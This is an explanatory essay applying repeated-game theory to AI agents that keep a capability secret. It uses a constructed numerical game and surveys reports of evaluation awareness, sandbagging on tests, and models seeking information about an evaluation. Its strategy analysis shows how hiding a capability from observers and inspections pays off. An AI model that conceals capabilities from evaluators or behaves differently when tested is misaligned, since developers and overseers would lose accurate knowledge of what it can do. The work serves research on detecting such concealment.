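Player 2's side of the theorem is more fragile. Player 2 can use the approachability strategy without inferring anything about the state, but still needs the tables. Listing very many states to be safe creates another problem, because with infinitely many states, player 1 can sometimes keep an advantage over cav u that never shrinks. Sandomirskiy attributes this to an "infinite lack of knowledge" on player 2's side.

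If player 2 can see its own losses, however, it needs neither the tables nor the list. No-regret strategies, which Renault links closely to approachability, keep a player's long-run average loss at or below that of the best single column in hindsight. In state a of the hiding game that column is Right, which never loses anything, and in state b it is Left. A player 2 that knows nothing about either state would therefore hold player 1's average close to 0 in the long run, while one that knows both tables but sees only the rows cannot hold it below 1/4. This method does not help when the losses become known only at the end, as with a share whose final value is revealed after trading has stopped.

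## What follows for AI agents that hold secret capabilities?

Suppose two firms have AI agents negotiate for them repeatedly, and one agent may be able to predict the other side's offers. The firm that owns this agent knows whether it can, but the rival firm can only judge from the agent's behavior. Whether the agent has this ability is a state in Aumann and Maschler's sense, and once the payoffs are known, their theorem can be used to calculate what keeping it secret is worth. Nobody has measured such payoffs, so the example below uses made-up numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

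### A constructed example: the capability game

Player 1 has the capability with probability p. We call it a holder if it does and a non-holder otherwise. In each round, it chooses between Ordinary and Exploit, a move that benefits it only if it is a holder. Player 2 chooses whether to take precautions (Guard) or not (Open).

| | Holder: Guard | Holder: Open | Non-holder: Guard | Non-holder: Open |
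|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit** | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| **Ordinary** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Precautions stop the bold move, but player 2 loses 1 point by taking them when player 1 is only doing ordinary business. Without precautions, player 2 loses 4 points if player 1 has the secret capability and makes the bold move, and gains 1 point if player 1 tries the move without the capability and fails.

If player 2 knows it faces a holder, the holder should play Exploit in one round out of five, which earns 0.8 against either column. If player 2 knows it faces a non-holder, it plays Open and the non-holder earns 0.

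If player 1 ignores what it knows, Exploit against Open is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, and the other cells stay the same. Up to p = 0.2 this is not positive, so player 2 never needs to guard and u(p) is 0. At higher beliefs, suppose that player 1 plays Exploit with probability x. It earns 1 − x against Guard and (5p − 1)x against Open. These are equal at x = 1/(5p), so

u(p) = max(0, 1 − 1/(5p)).

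The graph of u is flat up to p = 0.2, then rises more and more slowly to u = 0.8. The graph of cav u is a straight line from p = 0 to the point on the curve where u(p)/p is largest, which is at p = 0.4, where u is 0.5. So cav u(p) is 1.25p up to p = 0.4 and equals u(p) above it.

In a single round, a non-holder should never play Exploit, because Ordinary does better against both Guard and Open. If a holder plays Exploit with probability x, player 1's average payoff is 1 − px against Guard and 4px against Open. The one-shot value is therefore 0.8 when p is at least 0.2, and 4p when p is lower.

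| Probability of the capability | One-shot value | Long run, full revelation | Long run, hiding: u | Long-run value: cav u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### Non-holders pay for the secret

At p = 0.5, player 1 should hide whether it has the capability by playing Exploit in 40 percent of rounds either way, and player 2 guards in 60 percent. A holder then earns 1.0 per round, compared with 0.8 if player 2 knew it had the capability, because player 2 guards less often when it is unsure. A non-holder earns 0.2 instead of 0, because player 2 would never guard against a known non-holder.

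A holder plays Exploit 40 percent of the time in both the one-round game and the long game. A non-holder never plays Exploit in the one-round game, but in the long game it imitates a holder by playing Exploit just as often. While player 2 guards 60 percent of the time, a non-holder earns an average of −0.4 from Exploit and 0.6 from Ordinary, so it loses an average of 1 point each time it imitates a holder. Half of the players are non-holders and they imitate in 40 percent of rounds, so the average loss is 0.2 per round, which accounts for the whole difference between the one-shot value of 0.8 and the long-run value of 0.6.

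A holder therefore can't use the capability and stay hidden unless non-holders imitate it. If they refused, the first Exploit would identify a holder, so a holder could keep its secret only by never using the capability. Player 2 would then leave everything open and concede nothing to either type. For a firm, this means committing to occasional bold moves, even if its agent turns out not to have the capability. In each round that calls for a bold move, a non-holder is tempted to skip it to avoid losing the point.

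At p = 0.2, player 1 gets 0 by hiding what it knows and 0.16 by revealing all of it, but it can get 0.25 by revealing part of it. For partial revelation, a non-holder randomizes once before the first round. With probability 0.625 it plays Ordinary in every round, which reveals that it is a non-holder, and otherwise it imitates a holder. Holders and imitators both play Exploit half the time.

In 100 such contests, player 1 is a holder in 20 and a non-holder in 80. Of the non-holders, 50 identify themselves and 30 imitate. Holders and imitators both play the bolder pattern, so when player 2 sees it, the chance of facing a holder is 20 in 50, or 40 percent. Player 1 averages 0.5 in the 50 contests with the bolder pattern and 0 in the rest. A holder earns 1.25. A non-holder earns 0 whether it imitates or identifies itself, so it has no reason to overrule the random draw that decides between them.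 At any prior up to 40 percent, three non-holders must imitate for every two holders.

### From the example to real agents

These results are proved from the assumptions of the example. Applying them to real AI agents is an analogy, because real interests are seldom exactly opposed and perhaps nobody knows the payoffs or the prior. Player 1 could also be either the agent or its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The analogy is still useful for asking which inputs to the calculation change when the player is software.

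*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can easily duplicate software and so spread the cost of training over millions of instances. If a model has a secret capability, its copies normally have it too, so one copy that carelessly reveals it can expose all the others.

Opponents can detect much smaller leaks if they pool their logs. Suppose an agent plays Exploit 45 percent of the time when it holds a secret capability and 35 percent of the time when it doesn't. A rival who watches one agent needs about 260 rounds to tell the two cases apart with 95 percent reliability. Rivals who combine the logs of 260 copies need only one round from each. The agent also can't treat its opponents separately if they watch each other, as the two opponents in Pahl's model do.

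Having many copies helps player 1 when they all act at once, because opponents can't learn from one copy's action before they face another. If each copy meets one opponent once, at the same moment, each can get the one-shot value of 0.8, however many copies there are. A large fleet therefore increases the gain from a single burst, but reduces the gain from a long period of careless use.

**Rivals can study the policy.** Player 1's guarantee of cav u(p) holds even if the rival knows its strategy. A rival with access to the same model can run it thousands of times and count how often it takes each action, but the rival still needs to know how the model would behave in each state. Hammond and colleagues doubt that an observer can always learn this about an advanced agent from inputs and outputs alone.

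**Memory resets affect hints more than hiding.** At p = 0.5 the agent needs no memory, since it plays Exploit with the same probability in every round. At p = 0.2 a non-holder must keep its one draw, as in the hinting game. If an agent forgot its draw after each session and made a new one, it would play Exploit in about 19 percent of all rounds as a non-holder and 50 percent as a holder. If player 1 kept doing this after an opponent had learned whether it faced a holder, player 1 would average −0.05 per round, worse than the 0.16 from telling the truth. Copies that draw independently have the same problem.

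**Some observers can inspect an agent's internal workings.** A developer can do this, and so can anyone else if the model's weights are public. Inspection adds an observation beyond the agent's actions, so it can lower the value of a secret even though better inference can't. At an even prior, an inspection that is right four times out of five moves player 2's belief to 80 or 20 percent and lowers the long-run value from 0.6 to 0.5. A perfect inspection lowers it to 0.4. If the capability is rarer, a weak inspection may not lower the value at all, as in the hinting game. For example, if the prior is 20 percent and the result moves it to 10 or 30 percent with equal probability, player 1 still averages 0.25.

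Looking inside AI models doesn't necessarily become easier as they improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

An inspection result that finds no capability also goes out of date. Suppose an agent without the capability has a 10 percent chance of acquiring it each month, for instance through an update. If a perfect inspection finds nothing, player 2's belief that the agent has the capability should rise from zero to 27 percent after three months and 41 percent after five.

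### Secrets that soon expire

Rivals may match an AI capability quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

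A short life favours early use, as low persistence does in Axelrod and Iliev's formula for cyber weapons. How strongly it does so in the capability game depends on how many times player 2 can respond before the secret expires. Suppose that the secret expires with probability λ after each round and is worth nothing afterwards. At p = 0.5, let non-holders play Exploit less often in the first round, by an amount b, and let player 1 hide from then on. Player 1 gains b/2 in the first round. Its average in each later round falls by 5b²/12, because player 2 has learned something. For λ up to 1/3, the best choice is

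b = 0.6λ/(1 − λ).

With an average life of four months, this gives the following rates.

| Player 2 reassesses | λ | How often a non-holder should imitate in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.008 | 39% |
| Every week | 0.06 | 36% |
| Every month | 0.25 | 20% |
| Every two months | 0.5 | Never |

A four-month secret is almost as worth protecting as a permanent one if the rival reviews its defences every day. If the rival takes two months to react, player 1 should play the first round as if it were the only one. If both sides know when the secret expires, player 1 can also stop imitating in the last round.

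Epoch AI's figures are only a rough guide to how long a particular secret lasts. They compare the scores of models that others could test, so a capability that a developer kept to itself would not appear in them. A capability can also keep its value after rivals acquire it, since the opponent may still have no defence against it.

A developer that trains new models every few months may also regain its secret, since rivals can infer less and less about the next model from what they know of the last. Its situation is closer to the changing states that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues studied than to a fixed one, so it may have reason to reveal information more than once.

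### When both sides would gain from disclosure

In the capability game, neither type benefits from proving what it is. At p = 0.5, disclosure would lower the payoff of either a holder or a non-holder by 0.2 per round. In a zero-sum game, no agreement about disclosure could make both sides better off.

Rivals can often gain from cooperating, if only by avoiding a damaging fight. But agents that are unsure of each other's capabilities may end up in a conflict that neither wanted, like the states in Fearon's model. Hammond and colleagues warn that general progress in AI may not remove this problem, because it comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

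If players can prove what they know, they sometimes disclose it voluntarily, which solves the problem. The strongest type discloses to avoid being taken for average. Silence then suggests a weaker type, so the strongest of the remaining types discloses as well, and so on until silence indicates the weakest type. Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how it can fail when proof reveals too much.

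In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 2 is either weak or strong, and it also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who measured its strength would find the weak point too. The following numbers, which are constructed, fit their description:

- The territory is worth 100, and a war costs each country 10.
- Country 2 would win a war with probability 20 percent if weak and 70 percent if strong. It is strong with probability 30 percent.
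- A sneak attack on the weak point gains country 1 10 points and costs country 2 15. An attack on the wrong place costs country 1 20, so it won't guess.

War is worth 10 to a weak country 2 and 60 to a strong one. If country 1 offers 60, either type accepts and country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 10, a weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 90, and a strong one fights, leaving country 1 with 20 on average. Country 1 does better with the lower offer, which gives it an expected 69 but leads to war whenever country 2 is strong, 30 percent of the time.

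A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, and it would receive an offer of 60. But doing so would also reveal its weak point, and it would then lose 15 to a sneak attack, so it prefers to fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other side's device. Country 2's device discloses everything, but only if the other device is bound not to attack and to offer 15 if country 2 is weak or 65 if it is strong.

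| | Country 1 | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 69 | 10 | 60 |
| Conditional disclosure | 70 | 15 | 65 |

All of them gain, and there is no war. A weak country 2 would like to claim the 65 but cannot, because the disclosure is verified. Without verification, the agreement would have to remove country 2's reason to lie, as in the supplier's choice between "poor" and "good" stock, and doing that usually wastes some of the possible gains.

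Suppose AI agents use devices that disclose their secrets only to players that keep to an arrangement. By a general theorem, the players can then reach in equilibrium any outcome that gives each of them at least what the others could hold it to while keeping their own secrets from it. These outcomes always include some that waste nothing. The condition on disclosure matters because a punishment may only work if the player being punished doesn't know the punishers' secrets.

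The programs must avoid an endless loop in which each one's decision to disclose depends on the other's. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction, each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other does, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without running the simulation. A shared random signal makes both programs skip the simulation at the same moments, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. The programs can't detect how deep in the chain they are. If a program could detect that it was being simulated, it might cooperate in the simulation but not in the real interaction.

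A player that deviates to exploit the occasional unconditional cooperation gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. This is about 2 percent of that payoff if ε is 1 percent and 0.2 percent if ε is 0.1 percent.

This theorem, like Aumann and Maschler's, is about idealised players. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency or ability to commit. A program's source code may also contain the secret it is supposed to protect. They suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the private information, or placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they could read each other completely. The environment would release only the copies' agreed decisions and delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything else.

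A commitment may also be hard to recognise in a neural network, where it can be implicit in a huge number of parameters. Agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it, which rivals with the most to hide are least likely to do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar objection, that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that the resulting systems may be incompatible.

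### What has been observed

The evidence on AI systems outside matrix games covers separate parts of this problem, one of which is the trade-off between using an advantage and hiding it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, a tactic for misleading other traders, in a simulated market. The tactic could adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but it became less effective as it did so. The theory would predict this result, but the study used specialised trading programs, and the detectors looked for a known tactic, not a hidden capability.

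Another part is whether tests reveal what a model can do. Some recent models behave differently when they recognise a test, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, and a tentative outside check by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. It is less clear how much this matters. Developers report their tests of a model in a system card, and cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

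*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. Suppose that a model is as likely as not to have a capability. By Bayes' rule, a clean test result lowers that probability to 9 percent if the test would find the capability nine times out of ten, but only to 33 percent if it would find it half the time. In the capability game, the long-run value would be 0.11 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

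If a test misses a capability, the agent is not necessarily hiding it. The test may have been badly designed, or the model may have failed for an ordinary reason. A model that deliberately held back in a test would be closer to a holder that plays Ordinary while someone is watching than to one following the strategy of the constructed example, in which both types act alike for the whole contest. Holding back can work if the observation ends before the opportunity to use the capability begins, but the model gains nothing while it holds back.

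In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet pose an immediate risk of escaping human control, but stressed that the relevant abilities were improving. Researchers had seen these abilities in rudimentary form in laboratories, where the systems typically failed in basic ways or were caught. Kumari describes an incident later that year, outside the laboratory and involving the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. The incident is evidence of what agents may do to succeed at a task, but not of an agent rationing a secret over time.

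Developers disclose a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It also reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and says that the model remains far from replacing the company's research staff. External tests supported the last finding. The card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low. That rating is Anthropic's own, and it depends partly on tests of the kind just discussed.

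Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. The form for general use has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The developer discloses the capability but restricts who can use it. In the terms of the constructed example, everyone knows that player 1 is a holder, but most users can't play Exploit.

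A developer in a zero-sum contest would have no reason to publish what is in these cards if its opponent considered both possibilities equally likely. But these developers also have customers to attract and regulators to satisfy, so their interests are not simply opposed to their readers' interests. The cards can't show how common secrecy is, because they would not include a capability that a developer successfully kept secret.

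Researchers could look for the strategy itself by comparing two versions of an agent that differ only in whether they have a harmless test capability. In a repeated game, they would count how often each version made the bold move and check whether the version without the capability accepted losses to imitate the other. At the rates used above, 45 and 35 percent, about 260 independent rounds would be enough to tell them apart.
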